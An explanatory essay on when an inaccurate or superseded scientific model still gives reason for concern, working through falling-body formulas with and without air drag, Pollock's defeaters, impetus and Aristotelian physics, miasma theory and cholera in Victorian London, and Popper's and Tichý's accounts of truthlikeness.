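# Can an inaccurate model still give reason for concern about a risk?

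## The question and the terms it needs

A scientific model is a simplified representation of part of the world, such as an equation, a computer simulation or a scale replica. People often learn of a danger from a model before anyone has experienced it, as when engineers calculate that a bridge will sway or epidemiologists calculate that an infection will spread. Every model is inaccurate in some way, usually on purpose, and a sceptic can nearly always point to the inaccuracy. The question is when the model's result still gives reason for concern despite the inaccuracy. It belongs to the philosophy of science, which studies how evidence supports conclusions, and to the theory of rational decision, which studies how to act on uncertain conclusions.

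### A brick and a sheet of paper

School physics gives the speed of an object that has fallen from rest through a height h as v = √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. For a fall of 30 metres, about the height of a ten-storey building, the formula gives about 24 metres per second, or 87 kilometres an hour. It doesn't include mass or shape, so it gives the same speed for any object that falls from that height.

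The formula leaves out air resistance, or drag. NASA's *Falling Object with Air Resistance* gives drag as D = Cd × ρV²A/2, where Cd is a coefficient that depends on the object's shape, ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed and A is the area the object presents to the air. As the object speeds up, drag grows until it equals the object's weight, W. The speed then stays constant, and NASA's *Terminal Velocity Interactive* gives it as √(2W/(Cd × ρA)).

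The table applies these equations to a brick and a sheet of office paper. The drag coefficient of 1.28 is for a flat plate and comes from NASA's *Shape Effects on Drag*. The air density of 1.229 kilograms per cubic metre is the sea-level value Benson gives in a NASA guide to model rockets. The masses and sizes are typical.

| | Brick, widest face down | Sheet of A4 paper, flat |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 2.5 kg | 5 g |
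| Landing speed, air left out | 24 m/s | 24 m/s |
| Terminal velocity | 38 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Landing speed, air included | 22 m/s | 1 m/s |

A model that ignores air resistance makes the same false assumption about a falling brick and a falling sheet of paper. The error for the brick is about 10 per cent, too small to matter to anyone standing underneath, but the answer for the paper is too high by a factor of 24, so the warning is baseless. Knowing that a model is inaccurate therefore isn't enough to tell whether its warning is justified.

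In *Dimensional analysis, falling bodies, and the fine art of not solving differential equations*, the physicist Craig Bohren (2004) distinguishes the two cases by the ratio of the height of the drop to the distance an object must fall before it nears its terminal velocity. That distance is about 140 metres for the brick and 10 centimetres for the paper, so their ratios are 0.2 and 300. For compact objects, the formula works well over long drops. Bohren estimates that the error in the time of fall reaches 10 per cent only at a drop of about 200 metres for a tennis ball and 2,000 metres for a shot put.

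Bohren discusses other effects that the formula ignores. Gravity weakens with height, which matters by less than 0.01 per cent for drops of up to a kilometre. The Earth's rotation matters by around 1 per cent, by his estimate, and the correction for relativity is far smaller still. A critic could therefore list four falsehoods in the formula, but the brick would still endanger the person under it, so the number of errors in a model is a poor guide to whether its warning holds.

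The figure for the sheet of paper is itself rough, because it assumes that the sheet falls flat and steadily. *Coins falling in water* (2013) describes how falling cards and coins tend to flutter from side to side or tumble. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for the original warning to apply again.

### Models, targets and kinds of error

The *target* is the real process or system that a model is supposed to describe, here a particular brick falling from a particular roof. The *model* is the formula v = √(2gh). A *theory* is a general body of claims from which people build models of many different targets. Newton's mechanics is the theory behind this formula and behind models of pendulums and planets. A model can fail even when its theory doesn't. For example, the formula fails for a falling piece of paper, but Newton's second law gives a sensible answer once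 drag is included.

Wenmackers and Vanpoucke (2012), in *Models and Simulations in Material Science*, borrow the philosopher R. I. G. Hughes's three-step account of how people learn about a target by working on a model. In denotation, the modeller ties elements of the model to features of the world, as when v stands for the speed of the brick. Demonstration takes place wholly inside the model, and here it is a line of algebra. In interpretation, the modeller translates the result back into a statement about the world. The algebra is the same for the brick and the sheet of paper, and correct for both. The error with the sheet occurs at interpretation, when someone reads "24 metres per second" as a fact about a real sheet.

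An *idealisation* is a deliberate assumption that the modeller knows is false of the target, such as the absence of air. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the target that is close to correct in stated respects, such as "about 24 metres per second" for a brick that lands at 22. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes the two by what they refer to. In his usage, an approximation describes the real object inexactly, while an idealisation is a second object, real or imaginary, some of whose properties resemble those of the first. Here the second object would be a mass in a vacuum, which the formula describes exactly. Wenmackers and Vanpoucke instead use "idealisation" for the deliberate omission, which is generally what people argue about in disputes over warnings.

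Norton sets no general limit on the error in an approximation, because an error of 10 per cent may be good in one context and an egregious mismatch in another. For example, ibiblio, an online archive, describes a laboratory experiment in which the experimenters record the position of a heavy falling weight every sixtieth of a second. The vacuum equation fits the data so well that they can calculate an accurate value of g. An error of 10 per cent would ruin that measurement, but it would not matter to a pedestrian below a falling weight.

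Errors also differ in whether better numbers would fix them. A *parameter error* is a wrong number in equations of the right form. Someone who gives the sheet of paper a drag coefficient of 0.5, the top of NASA's range for a sphere, will calculate a terminal velocity of 1.6 metres per second instead of 1.0, and using the right coefficient corrects this. A *structural error* is a wrong form of equation, which no choice of numbers can fix. If someone keeps v = √(2gh) for the paper and lowers g until the formula gives the correct 1 metre per second for a drop of 30 metres, it will give 0.3 for a drop of 3 metres and 2 for a drop of 120, while the real sheet lands at about 1 from all three heights.

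Adding the missing piece does not always help. Norton illustrates his distinction with a body whose drag is proportional to its speed, a law that makes the mathematics easy. Bohren notes that textbooks often use this law, and that it holds for cloud droplets but not for falling objects large enough to see easily. Using it for a brick would replace one structural error, leaving out drag, with another, the wrong drag law.

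### Three grades of concern

"Reason for concern" can mean at least three things, each more demanding than the last. It can mean a reason to pay attention, as when a pedestrian looks up. It can mean a reason to investigate, which here involves going up to the roof to find out what is lying there and how much it weighs. Or it can mean a reason to take disruptive precautions, such as closing the street.

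Glancing up takes a second, so the possibility of a dangerous fall is enough to justify it, and even someone who has never thought about air resistance can learn of that possibility from the crude formula. An investigation takes up someone's afternoon, so there must also be something to find out that could change what people do next. Closing the street takes trade away from shopkeepers and sends pedestrians along another road with its own hazards. To justify it, someone has to estimate how likely a fall is, how bad it would be and how much the closure would help. The formula bears only on the severity, because it includes nothing about the chance that an object will come loose.

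People who argue about a warning can easily be talking about different grades of concern. A critic might show that a model can't justify closing the street and conclude that nobody needs to look up, while an advocate might show that ignoring the risk overhead would be careless and ask for the street to be closed.

### The two arguments

The argument for concern runs as follows.

1. In the model, a certain harm follows.
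2. The target shares the features of the model that produce the harm.
3. Therefore there is reason for concern that the target will produce the harm.

The argument against has the same length and the opposite conclusion.

1. The derivation of the harm uses at least one false assumption.
2. A derivation from false assumptions supports nothing.
3. Therefore the model gives no reason for concern.

Both first premises are usually easy to check, and each argument depends on its second.

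The argument for concern depends on which features produce the harm. A dangerous landing requires only that the object's weight exceed the drag by a good margin for most of the way down. The brick meets this condition, since the drag on it reaches only about a third of its weight by the time it lands. The paper fails it within the first few centimetres. If the harm required a vacuum instead, the premise would be false of both objects, since both fall through air.

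Norton gives an example in which the result depends entirely on an idealisation. Physicists sometimes model a crystal as a chain of masses joined by springs, and for convenience they may treat the chain as infinitely long. An infinite chain can start moving spontaneously, which violates the conservation of energy, but no finite chain can do this. A worry that real crystals might shake themselves apart would therefore rest on the infinite number of masses, a feature no real crystal has.

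A valid deduction with a false premise does not guarantee its conclusion. The argument against concern relies on a much stronger claim, that a derivation from false assumptions gives no support to its conclusion. The brick is a counterexample to it. If we replace the false assumption "there is no air" with the true one "drag stays well below the weight", the conclusion barely changes. The claim would also rule out nearly all use of models, since all models are wrong, as the statistician George Box is usually credited with saying.

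A stronger version of the argument is partly right. It holds that a derivation from false assumptions supports nothing until someone gives a reason to think the errors harmless, and that this reason then provides the support without the model. Once the full calculation with drag is done, nobody needs √(2gh) for the brick. But people can quite often put a limit on an error without having the better model. Bohren, for example, estimates the size of the drag error by comparing two lengths, without solving the equation of motion. Someone who has done only that needs both the crude formula and the estimate to have a warning.

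### What finding a flaw does to a conclusion

Good reasoning is *defeasible* if new information, called a *defeater*, can oblige a person to withdraw the conclusion without withdrawing the evidence for it. The philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, and then sees a black one. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, but not a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom everyone trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's report is no longer a reason to believe his claim, but he may still have been right by accident.

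"The formula leaves out air" is an undercutting defeater. It weakens the inference from the formula to the landing speed but gives no evidence of what that speed is. People are confident that the paper is harmless because of a separate, rebutting defeater, either the calculation that it lands at 1 metre per second or the memory of having watched paper fall. For the brick, Bohren's ratio defeats the objection about air by showing that the omission is minor, and this reinstates the warning. Pollock's scheme allows for such reinstatement. In his example, Simon's attack on Herbert reinstates the belief that all swans are white.

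A closed parcel sits on the edge of a roof. Before doing any physics, a passer-by puts the chance that it would injure someone it landed on at one in five. After applying the formula, he raises this to nine in ten. Then a friend points out that the formula leaves out air resistance and that, for all either of them knows, the parcel is nearly weightless. If this removes the formula's support, he should go back to one in five. To go lower, he would need a fact about the parcel, for instance that it is empty. Similarly, if one model predicts a harm and an equally trustworthy one does not, their conflict gives no ground for ruling the harm out. Pollock advises withholding belief when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about the rain, and a person who withholds belief about a danger has not concluded that it is absent.

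A conclusion can also be supported by more than one argument, and on Pollock's account it stays justified as long as at least one of them is undefeated. A roofer who fears falling parcels because one broke a colleague's shoulder still has reason for his fear after he hears that the formula ignores air resistance. Scott Sturgeon has argued that undercutting defeaters work only in combination with a person's beliefs about what the threatened belief rests on. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this and defends Pollock. On either view, it makes sense to ask what a concern rests on before declaring it refuted.

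Inferring that there is no danger because an argument for danger fails is an example of the argument from fallacy, also called the fallacy fallacy. However, if competent people have searched hard for a danger using methods that would probably have found it, and every argument they produced has failed, that record is some evidence of safety. The evidence comes from the quality of the search, so a single failed argument provides very little.

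The opposite mistake is to admit the flaw but trust the model as fully as before. It comes from a habit psychologists call belief perseverance, which is keeping a belief after losing the evidence that led to it. The passer-by makes this mistake if he agrees that the formula ignores air resistance but still tells everyone that the parcel will land at 24 metres per second, perhaps because he has no other figure. The figure is still useful as an upper limit, because in still air drag can only slow a falling parcel. The true speed may be as low as 1 metre per second, and he will not know it until somebody weighs the parcel.

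## Discarded theories that warned of real dangers

Many warnings have come from *superseded theories*, which people once believed outright and have since replaced, unlike formulas that physicists knowingly simplify by leaving out air. When a theory is replaced, it isn't obvious what to do with the fears and precautions that came with it. The cases below range from intuitive beliefs about moving objects to the medical theory behind London's sewers.

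### Folk physics

*Folk physics* is the set of untaught beliefs people use to predict how everyday objects move. In 1980 the Johns Hopkins psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green published a test of these beliefs. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported the results that December. Of the 47 students tested, 15 had never formally studied physics, 22 had taken one high-school course and 10 had completed at least one college course. They looked at diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and drew where each ball would go once nothing forced it to curve.

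The correct answer was a straight line in every case, but many students drew a path that kept curving. 33 per cent did so for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51 per cent for a spiral tube, and 30 per cent for a ball whirled on a string.

In interviews, some students said that the tube or the string had given the ball a curving "momentum" that would gradually run out. McCloskey (1983) concluded in *Naive Theories of Motion* that people acquire well-developed theories of motion through experience, and that these resemble the medieval theory that a push gives an object an internal force, called *impetus*, which keeps it moving and slowly drains away. Newton's mechanics has no such force, and a moving body keeps its speed and direction until something outside it changes them.

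McCloskey also studied what people expect when a moving carrier drops an object. McLaren, Wood and McLaren (2013), in *Naïve Physics*, use the example of a cannonball. If a cannon fires the ball horizontally off a cliff, people usually draw a path that goes outwards and down. If an overhead conveyor carries the ball to the edge at the same speed and lets go, they are much more likely to say it will drop straight down, although the physics is identical. The impetus theory explains the difference, because in that theory the cannon gives the ball impetus and the conveyor doesn't. Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985), in *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, asked children about a ball dropped from a moving model train. Preschool and kindergarten children generally thought it would fall straight down, and they thought the same of a ball that rolled off a table.

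For someone standing under a cliff, impetus theory and Newtonian mechanics lead to the same advice, which is to move away because a loose rock will come down hard. The advice from impetus theory goes wrong when safety depends on where the object lands. Suppose a brick slides off the side of a lorry's load, 3 metres above the road, at 50 kilometres an hour. It takes about 0.8 seconds to fall and travels about 11 metres forward. Someone who believes it will fall straight down is right to fear the brick, but may feel safe standing 11 metres up the road, where it will land.

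McLaren and colleagues doubt that a theory produces these errors. They gave psychology students at Exeter eight problems about falling objects, with the same physics but different settings. When a bird dropped an ice cream or a plane dropped a crate, about three-quarters of the answers had the object falling straight down or backwards. When a swinging monkey dropped a banana or a cricket bowler dropped the ball at the point of release, nearly three-quarters had it travelling forwards. Something was carrying the object in all four cases, so the impetus theory should have produced the same answer each time. One student justified an answer about a skateboarder with "That's how skaters do it." The researchers conclude that people extrapolate from remembered scenes and add the theory afterwards as a justification. They concede that people may instead hold the theory but have it overridden by memory.

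People can also act on better predictions than they can draw. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, describe an experiment on a swinging pendulum whose string is cut. Participants did extremely badly when they drew the path of the weight, and many of the drawings had the wrong general shape. They were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports a similar improvement when people had to catch a real ball coming out of a curved tube.

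If McLaren and colleagues are right, a hiker fears falling rock because he has seen heavy things fall, not because he believes in impetus. He would explain the fall by impetus if asked, but refuting that theory removes very little of his evidence for the danger. In the same way, the roofer still has reason to fear falling parcels after someone has criticised the formula.

### Aristotle on falling bodies

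The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2013) argues in *Aristotle's Physics* that Aristotle's theory of motion, from the fourth century BC, correctly approximates Newton's for bodies moving through a fluid, in the same technical sense that Newton's theory approximates Einstein's. He disputes the standard view that Aristotle blundered in teaching that heavier objects fall faster. The approximation applies to much of ordinary life, because everything people handle is surrounded by air or water.

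Rovelli starts from Newton's law and includes three forces on a falling body: its weight, the buoyancy of the fluid, and a resistance that grows with the square of the speed. For most objects in air the buoyancy is negligible, and the terminal velocity is

v = c√(W/ρ),

where W is the weight, ρ is the density of the fluid and c depends on the body's shape and size. This is the formula used for the brick and the sheet of paper, written in other letters. It implies that a heavier body of the same shape and size falls faster, that a body falls faster in a thinner medium, and that shape matters. Aristotle asserted all three.

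Aristotle did not know that the steady speed of an object falling through air is proportional to the square root of its weight. His text suggests that speed is directly proportional to weight, although Rovelli thinks the argument commits him only to some positive power of W/ρ, the weight divided by the density of the medium. Four sheets of office paper glued together and dropped flat weigh four times as much as one sheet and fall about twice as fast, at 2 metres per second instead of 1. Direct proportion would give 4 metres per second. The formula that ignores air gives 24 for both the single sheet and the glued sheets, so for paper Aristotle's rule is a far better guide than the one schools now teach.

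Speed is directly proportional to force in some conditions. *myPhysmatics* (2025) derives this for a trolley towed against friction that increases in proportion to speed. Once the trolley stops accelerating, its speed equals the towing force divided by the friction coefficient. Bohren accepts drag proportional to speed for cloud droplets but rejects it for objects large enough to see easily. Aristotle's rule would be generally true in a world filled with thick fluid, where friction dominates and things hardly accelerate.

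The rule fails when a body lands before it reaches terminal velocity. Rovelli notes that Philoponus saw this problem in the sixth century, when he pointed out that a lead ball does not reach the ground in half the time taken by a ball of half its weight. The brick that falls 30 metres lands at 22 metres per second, while still speeding up. A brick of the same size and half the weight would land at about 20 metres per second. Anyone who trusted direct proportion would expect 11 and badly underestimate the danger.

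Aristotle's rule made a falling body's speed inversely proportional to the density of the medium. He reasoned that a body in a vacuum, where the density is zero, would fall infinitely fast, and he concluded that a vacuum cannot exist. In fact, a body falling in a vacuum keeps accelerating until it hits something. Rovelli compares Aristotle's infinite speed to the infinities in modern physics, which physicists generally take as a sign that they are using a theory outside its range.

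Aristotle's theory also led to a false alarm. He explained floating by what a thing is made of, so wood floats, metal sinks, and a metal boat must sink. Archimedes found that floating depends on the ratio of a body's total weight to the volume of water it displaces. Rovelli says that Hellenistic shipbuilders then covered their hulls with a protective layer of metal, which reduced the need for cleaning, and that ships tripled in size in the third century BC. A shipowner who followed Aristotle would have given up this useful technique for no reason.

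Rovelli argues that Aristotle's contrast between natural and forced motion survives in Newton's contrast between a body left alone and a body under a force. One of his referees considered this no more than an analogy. Falling is a difficulty for Rovelli's view, because it is natural motion for Aristotle but forced motion for Newton. Rovelli answers that Newton kept the distinction and reclassified falling. This dispute doesn't affect the formula for falling speed. A more serious limit is that Rovelli's reconstruction of Aristotle's rule leaves both the constant and the power open. The rule therefore agrees with Newton on the direction of each effect, but that isn't enough to predict how fast a particular object will land.

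### Miasma and cholera

The *miasma theory* of disease is a harder case, because governments acted on it and many lives depended on the outcome. According to the theory, most or all disease came from breathing air corrupted by rotting matter. Halliday (2001), in *Death and miasma in Victorian London*, notes that most doctors believed the theory for much of the nineteenth century and that some people still believed it in the twentieth. He quotes a professor who wrote in 1844 that a butcher's wife grew fat by inhaling the smell of beef.

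Cholera is a bacterial infection of the gut that can kill within hours. People usually catch it by swallowing water or food contaminated with the faeces of the sick, but nobody had established this when the disease reached Britain in 1831. *The challenge of the COVID-19 pandemic* attributes more than 70,000 deaths in England and Wales to the epidemics of 1831 and 1848. The epidemic of 1853–54 killed about 23,000 people in Great Britain, 10,000 of them in London.

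Believers in miasma were largely right about where cholera would strike. *A Report on Epidemics and Endemics*, a nineteenth-century paper read to a medical society in New York State, describes a part of Bethnal Green, in east London, where cholera killed 211 people in fifteen days of 1849. The area measured 400 yards by 150, and excrement had piled up in some back yards until the ground was nearly level with the first floors of the houses. The report also describes the town of Gaimersheim, where water was so scarce that the inhabitants kept a pool of cesspool water for putting out fires. Cholera raged only near the pool, where nearly half of the residents caught it and nearly half of those died.

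The reformer Edwin Chadwick turned observations like these into policy. His 1842 report on the sanitary condition of the labouring population led up to the creation of a national Board of Health, of which he was a member (Paneth, 1998). *Edwin Chadwick* credits his findings with the Public Health Act of 1848, which set up local health boards and led to sewers and clean water supplies. The theory also appealed to reformers because, as *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* points out, it seemed to explain why disease was so common in the foul-smelling districts where the poor lived, and it helped to justify improving them.

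Sanitary reformers objected to polluted water too, but their theory gave them no reason to fear water that looked and smelled clean. In 1849, the London doctor John Snow published evidence that cholera followed shared water rather than shared air. When the disease broke out in Soho in 1854, he traced the deaths to a public pump in Broad Street. One of the dead was a widow in Hampstead, a district otherwise free of cholera. She had not been breathing Soho's air, but she had drunk water brought to her from the pump.

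The Board of Health replied that it saw "no reason to adopt this belief". Its members were strongly committed to the miasma theory, but they also had some arguments against Snow's. The epidemic was already declining when the parish removed the pump's handle, so the removal proved little. One reviewer remarked that wells were so common in London that almost any outbreak would have had one near its centre. The deaths in Hampstead were harder to dismiss, and even Snow's critics found them suggestive.

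In the 1840s and 1850s, according to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, the authorities banned cesspits in towns and channelled refuse directly into rivers. Chadwick knew that this polluted the water. *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* quotes his judgement that the consequences were almost insignificant compared with the illness caused by keeping the filth in crowded districts. This was a reasonable trade-off under the miasma theory. But London took some of its drinking water from the Thames, and *Eradicating the germs of pauperism* concludes that discharging the sewers into the river aggravated the spread of cholera. Cholera, which had made Chadwick prominent, kept coming back, and he had to resign in 1854.

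In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames stank so badly that Parliament could use its committee rooms only with deodorisers. *On the Influences of Non-Specific Emanations on the Public Health*, a nineteenth-century account, describes the sewage of nearly two million people fermenting in the middle of the city while people of every class predicted pestilence. If foul air caused epidemics, London should have had one. Anglo-Celtic Connections' *The Great Stink* (2017) reports fewer deaths registered in the City of London district in 1858 than in any year from 1850 to 1854. These figures show no sign of the predicted catastrophe, but they are a rough check by a family-history blogger on one small district, and more deaths were registered there in 1858 than in any other year from 1856 to 1860.

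The fear influenced Parliament anyway. Between 1859 and 1875, London built sewers that carried the sewage well downstream before releasing it. Another cholera epidemic came in 1866, before the work was finished, but *The challenge of the COVID-19 pandemic* credits the completed system with ridding the city of the disease.

### Danger, cause and remedy

People can recognize that something is dangerous, and even choose a good remedy, while being wrong about why it is dangerous. Victorian reformers were right that filth was dangerous but wrong about the reason. Some of their remedies were excellent and others were useless or harmful, and much of the difference was luck.

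British Online Archives' *Miasmas and Germs* describes a surgeon, Thomas Calley, who wanted to purify London's air in 1832 by firing off bags of gunpowder around the capital. This would have changed the air without removing the bacteria. Flushing waste into the Thames reduced the smell in people's homes but contaminated their drinking water with bacteria. The later sewers were also aimed at the smell, and they worked because they happened to carry the bacteria out of the city with it. All three measures made sense to someone who believed in miasma.

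Broad remedies tend to work despite a wrong explanation more often than precise ones do, as the hiker and the man by the lorry show on a smaller scale. The hiker has a false idea of impetus but is safe after stepping back from the cliff, because moving well away works whatever keeps a rock in motion. The man by the lorry has to know where the brick will land to step out of its way, so his false belief can get him hurt. Flushing the sewers was also a broad remedy, but it failed because it moved the danger from one group of people to another.

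The pattern of deaths in Bethnal Green justified the first two grades of concern, paying attention to filth and investigating it, whatever anyone believed about air. The third, spending heavily on a particular remedy, required much more confidence in the cause. London spent heavily on two remedies based on the same theory, and one of them helped spread the disease.

A false theory can also keep investigators from collecting the data they need to find the real cause. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes how the official statistics on cholera deaths recorded only what believers in miasma thought relevant. They included the elevation of the land, because miasma supposedly stayed close to the ground, but not where the victims got their water. In 1853 William Farr, who published the weekly figures, became interested in Snow's theory and added the water supply. He could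 do this without giving up miasma, because he only had to take a rival explanation seriously enough to record the facts that would test it.

### The pessimistic induction

Miasma theory is one of many theories that had some success and then proved false. The philosopher Larry Laudan based a general argument on such cases in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). The argument, which philosophers call the *pessimistic induction*, runs roughly as follows.

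1. Many past theories were successful, for instance in their predictions.
2. Scientists later found those theories to be false.
3. Therefore the success of a present theory is no reason to believe that it is even approximately true.

Laudan argued against *scientific realism*, the view that the success of our best theories is good evidence that they are at least close to the truth. Some critics reply that his examples are weak, because theories such as the crystal spheres that supposedly carried the planets were never among the most successful of their time. That objection doesn't apply to Newton's mechanics, which was enormously successful and, as Rovelli points out, gets the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong.

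Stathis Psillos gave a more ambitious answer in *Scientific Realism* (1999). He argued that a theory's success comes from particular parts of it, and that later theories have kept those parts. If he is right, the history of science gives grounds for optimism about the parts that make present theories successful, even if the rest is eventually thrown out.

One example is the caloric theory, which says that heat is a fluid called caloric that flows from hot bodies to cold ones and can't be created or destroyed. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used it to find out how much work a steam engine can do. He compared the engine to a water wheel. Caloric does work as it drops from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, just as water does when it drops past a wheel. Carnot then imagined an ideal engine that can also run in reverse, using work to lift caloric from the condenser to the boiler.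 If another engine got more work from the same drop, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse, returning all the caloric to the boiler with work left over. The two engines could then produce work indefinitely without using up any caloric. Carnot took this to be impossible, so he concluded that no engine can beat the ideal one, and that the ideal engine's performance depends only on the temperatures of the boiler and condenser.

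Carnot's fluid does not exist. Heat is energy in transit, and an engine turns some of it into work. The largest share that any engine can convert is 1 − Tc/Th, where Th and Tc are the boiler and condenser temperatures measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the limit is 21 per cent. At least 79 of every 100 units of heat that leave the boiler must then reach the condenser, whereas in Carnot's theory all 100 do. Yet his conclusion about the ideal engine holds without the fluid. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius derived it from the principle that heat does not pass by itself from a cold body to a hot one.

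Clausius did this 26 years after Carnot, and that delay weakens the reply. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, has objected that realists identify the parts responsible for a theory's success by looking at what later science kept, so it is no surprise that those parts survived. Psillos can point out that leading caloric theorists were already cautious about whether the fluid existed, so they had some idea at the time of which parts were uncertain. But people facing a possible danger have to decide what to do before the successor theory arrives. In 1850, the part of miasma theory that a believer trusted most would probably have been the claim that the smell was dangerous.

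He could have looked for better evidence without waiting for bacteriology. Filth, bad smells and contaminated water occurred together in most of London, so the death counts could not show which of them mattered. The useful evidence came from cases where they occurred separately. The Hampstead widow was exposed to the water but not the air, and in 1858 the whole city smelled but apparently had no epidemic. Together, these cases made contaminated water a more likely cause than smell. Psillos's distinction between the working and idle parts of a theory is therefore of some use for warnings, provided that people look for such cases and don't just trust the part of the theory that seems most obvious.

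The pessimistic induction has a different problem as an argument against heeding warnings. Even if Laudan is right that the theory behind a present warning will probably turn out to be false, it doesn't follow that the danger is probably unreal, because several theories can imply the same danger and only one of them has to be true. Falling rocks remained dangerous after physicists abandoned impetus theory, as did sewage after doctors abandoned miasma theory. But these examples don't show how often warnings from false theories come true. Historians remember miasma largely because of cholera and the sewers. A fair estimate would also have to include false alarms like the fear of the smell of beef, which nobody has counted.

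When an explanation turns out to be false, the observations people made while they believed it often still hold. Aristotle's readers could stop believing in natural places and still say that a stone falls faster than a leaf. Doctors who gave up the miasma theory could still say that cholera had killed 211 people in one filthy corner of Bethnal Green. In Pollock's terms, the discovery of the bacterium undercut the argument from bad air to disease but did not defeat the argument from the death counts.

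The observation behind a discarded theory usually supports fewer conclusions than the theory did. People die of cholera near sewage, which is a good reason to avoid sewage and to study how it affects them. But this observation doesn't show whether they are breathing in the cause or drinking it, so Chadwick could not have used it to determine whether it was safe to put sewage in the river.

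## Closeness to the truth and fitness for a purpose

People who defend a warning often say that the model behind it is approximately true. The falling-body formula seems to support them, since its warning holds for the brick, where the formula is nearly right, but fails for the sheet of paper, where it is badly wrong. But to use approximate truth as a standard, we need to know what makes one false claim closer to the truth than another, and whether the closer claim is always the better guide to danger.

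### Popper's definition

Philosophers call closeness to the truth *truthlikeness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates it with the number of planets in the solar system. There are eight, so anyone who says nine is wrong, but much less wrong than someone who says nine billion. Truthlikeness differs from probability. The claim that there are zero or more planets is certain to be true, yet "nine" describes the solar system far better.

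Karl Popper made the first serious attempt to define closeness to the truth, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He thought scientific theories were all likely to be false, and he wanted to explain how scientists could still make progress by replacing one with another. He called the true statements that follow from a theory its *truth content* and the false ones its *falsity content*. On his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has more truth content without more falsity content, or less falsity content without less truth content. "More" here means everything the other theory has plus something else.

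In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that this definition never ranks one false theory above another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the short proof, which is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose that a day is hot, rainy and windy. Ann predicted a cold, rainy and windy day, and Ben predicted a cold, dry and windy one. Ann made one mistake and Ben made two, so her theory ought to be closer to the truth.

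Ann's theory implies the truth "it is rainy", and Ben's doesn't. But hers also implies "it is cold and rainy", which is false because the day is hot, and Ben's doesn't imply that either. So her theory implies an extra falsehood as well as an extra truth. The same happens with any two false theories A and B if A implies a truth *a* that B doesn't. If *f* is any falsehood that A implies, then A also implies "*a* and *f*", which is false. B can't imply "*a* and *f*", because it would then imply *a*.

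Ann's theory also avoids one of Ben's falsehoods, "it is dry". In logic, however, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so "if it is cold, then it is dry" is true on a hot day. Ben's theory implies this truth. Ann's doesn't, because it implies "it is cold", and the two together would give "it is dry". In general, a theory that still implies a falsehood can't drop another one without losing a truth. If A implies a falsehood *f*, and B implies a falsehood *g* that A doesn't, then B implies the truth "if *f* then *g*" and A doesn't.

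Popper later said that he had accepted the criticism within minutes. He tried comparing truth content alone, but by that measure, adding another claim, however absurd, can bring a false theory closer to the truth. "There are nine planets and they are all made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Similarly, adding an earthquake prediction to a mistaken flood warning could bring the warning closer to the truth.

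### Counting errors

Tichý proposed instead to count how many basic facts a theory gets wrong. Ann's forecast then has one error, Ben's has two, and a forecast of a cold, dry, still day has three, which is the order most people would expect.

Suppose these forecasts are for a building site with a tower crane that only wind can damage. Carla predicts a hot, rainy, still day, so she is wrong only about the wind, while Ben is wrong about both the temperature and the rain. If the crew follow Carla's forecast, they will leave the crane unsecured in a gale, but if they follow Ben's, they will secure it. Ben's forecast is therefore the better guide to the danger, even though it contains more errors.

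If an error about wind had ten times the weight of the others, Carla would score ten and Ben two. But this would rank them for a particular purpose, because the weights reflect what matters for operating the crane. A farmer with hay drying in a field needs to know about rain, and would be right to prefer Carla.

Miller's deeper objection is that the count depends on the choice of vocabulary. A day is *minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The true weather is then hot, minnesotan and arizonan. People can describe every possible day equally exactly in either vocabulary, but the error counts differ.

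| Forecast | Errors about heat, rain and wind | Errors in the new vocabulary | Right about the wind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy (Ann) | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Cold, dry, windy (Ben) | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 | No |
| Hot, rainy, still (Carla) | 1 | 1 | No |

In the new words, Ann's forecast has three errors instead of one, and the forecast that got everything wrong now has only one. There is no logical reason to prefer the old words, although the new ones look contrived. A speaker who grew up with "minnesotan" could define a rainy day as one that is either hot and minnesotan or cold and not minnesotan.

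The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies that philosophers still defend. One is that some words pick out real properties in nature and others don't, so the count should use only the words that do. This requires people to find out which properties are real before comparing any theories. The other, which Tichý favoured, is that sentences in the two vocabularies don't express the same claims. But then two groups of forecasters with the same evidence could be at very different distances from the truth just because they used different vocabularies.

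The crew can ignore this dispute. Ann's forecast in the new vocabulary is "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan". A cold day that isn't arizonan must be windy, so the crew would secure the crane whichever version they read. Changing the vocabulary can change the number of errors in a forecast without changing what the forecast implies about the wind.

Also, in practice, nobody can count the errors in a forecast without knowing the weather. One solution is to average the score over every possible kind of day, weighting each by its probability. But a crew with those probabilities could just look up the probability of wind and would not need the score.

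### Adequacy for a purpose

George Box argued in 1976 that since all models are wrong, scientists should look for what is importantly wrong, because "it is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad" (quoted in Stark, 2022, *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*). For the crane crew, an error in the wind matters much more than an error in the temperature.

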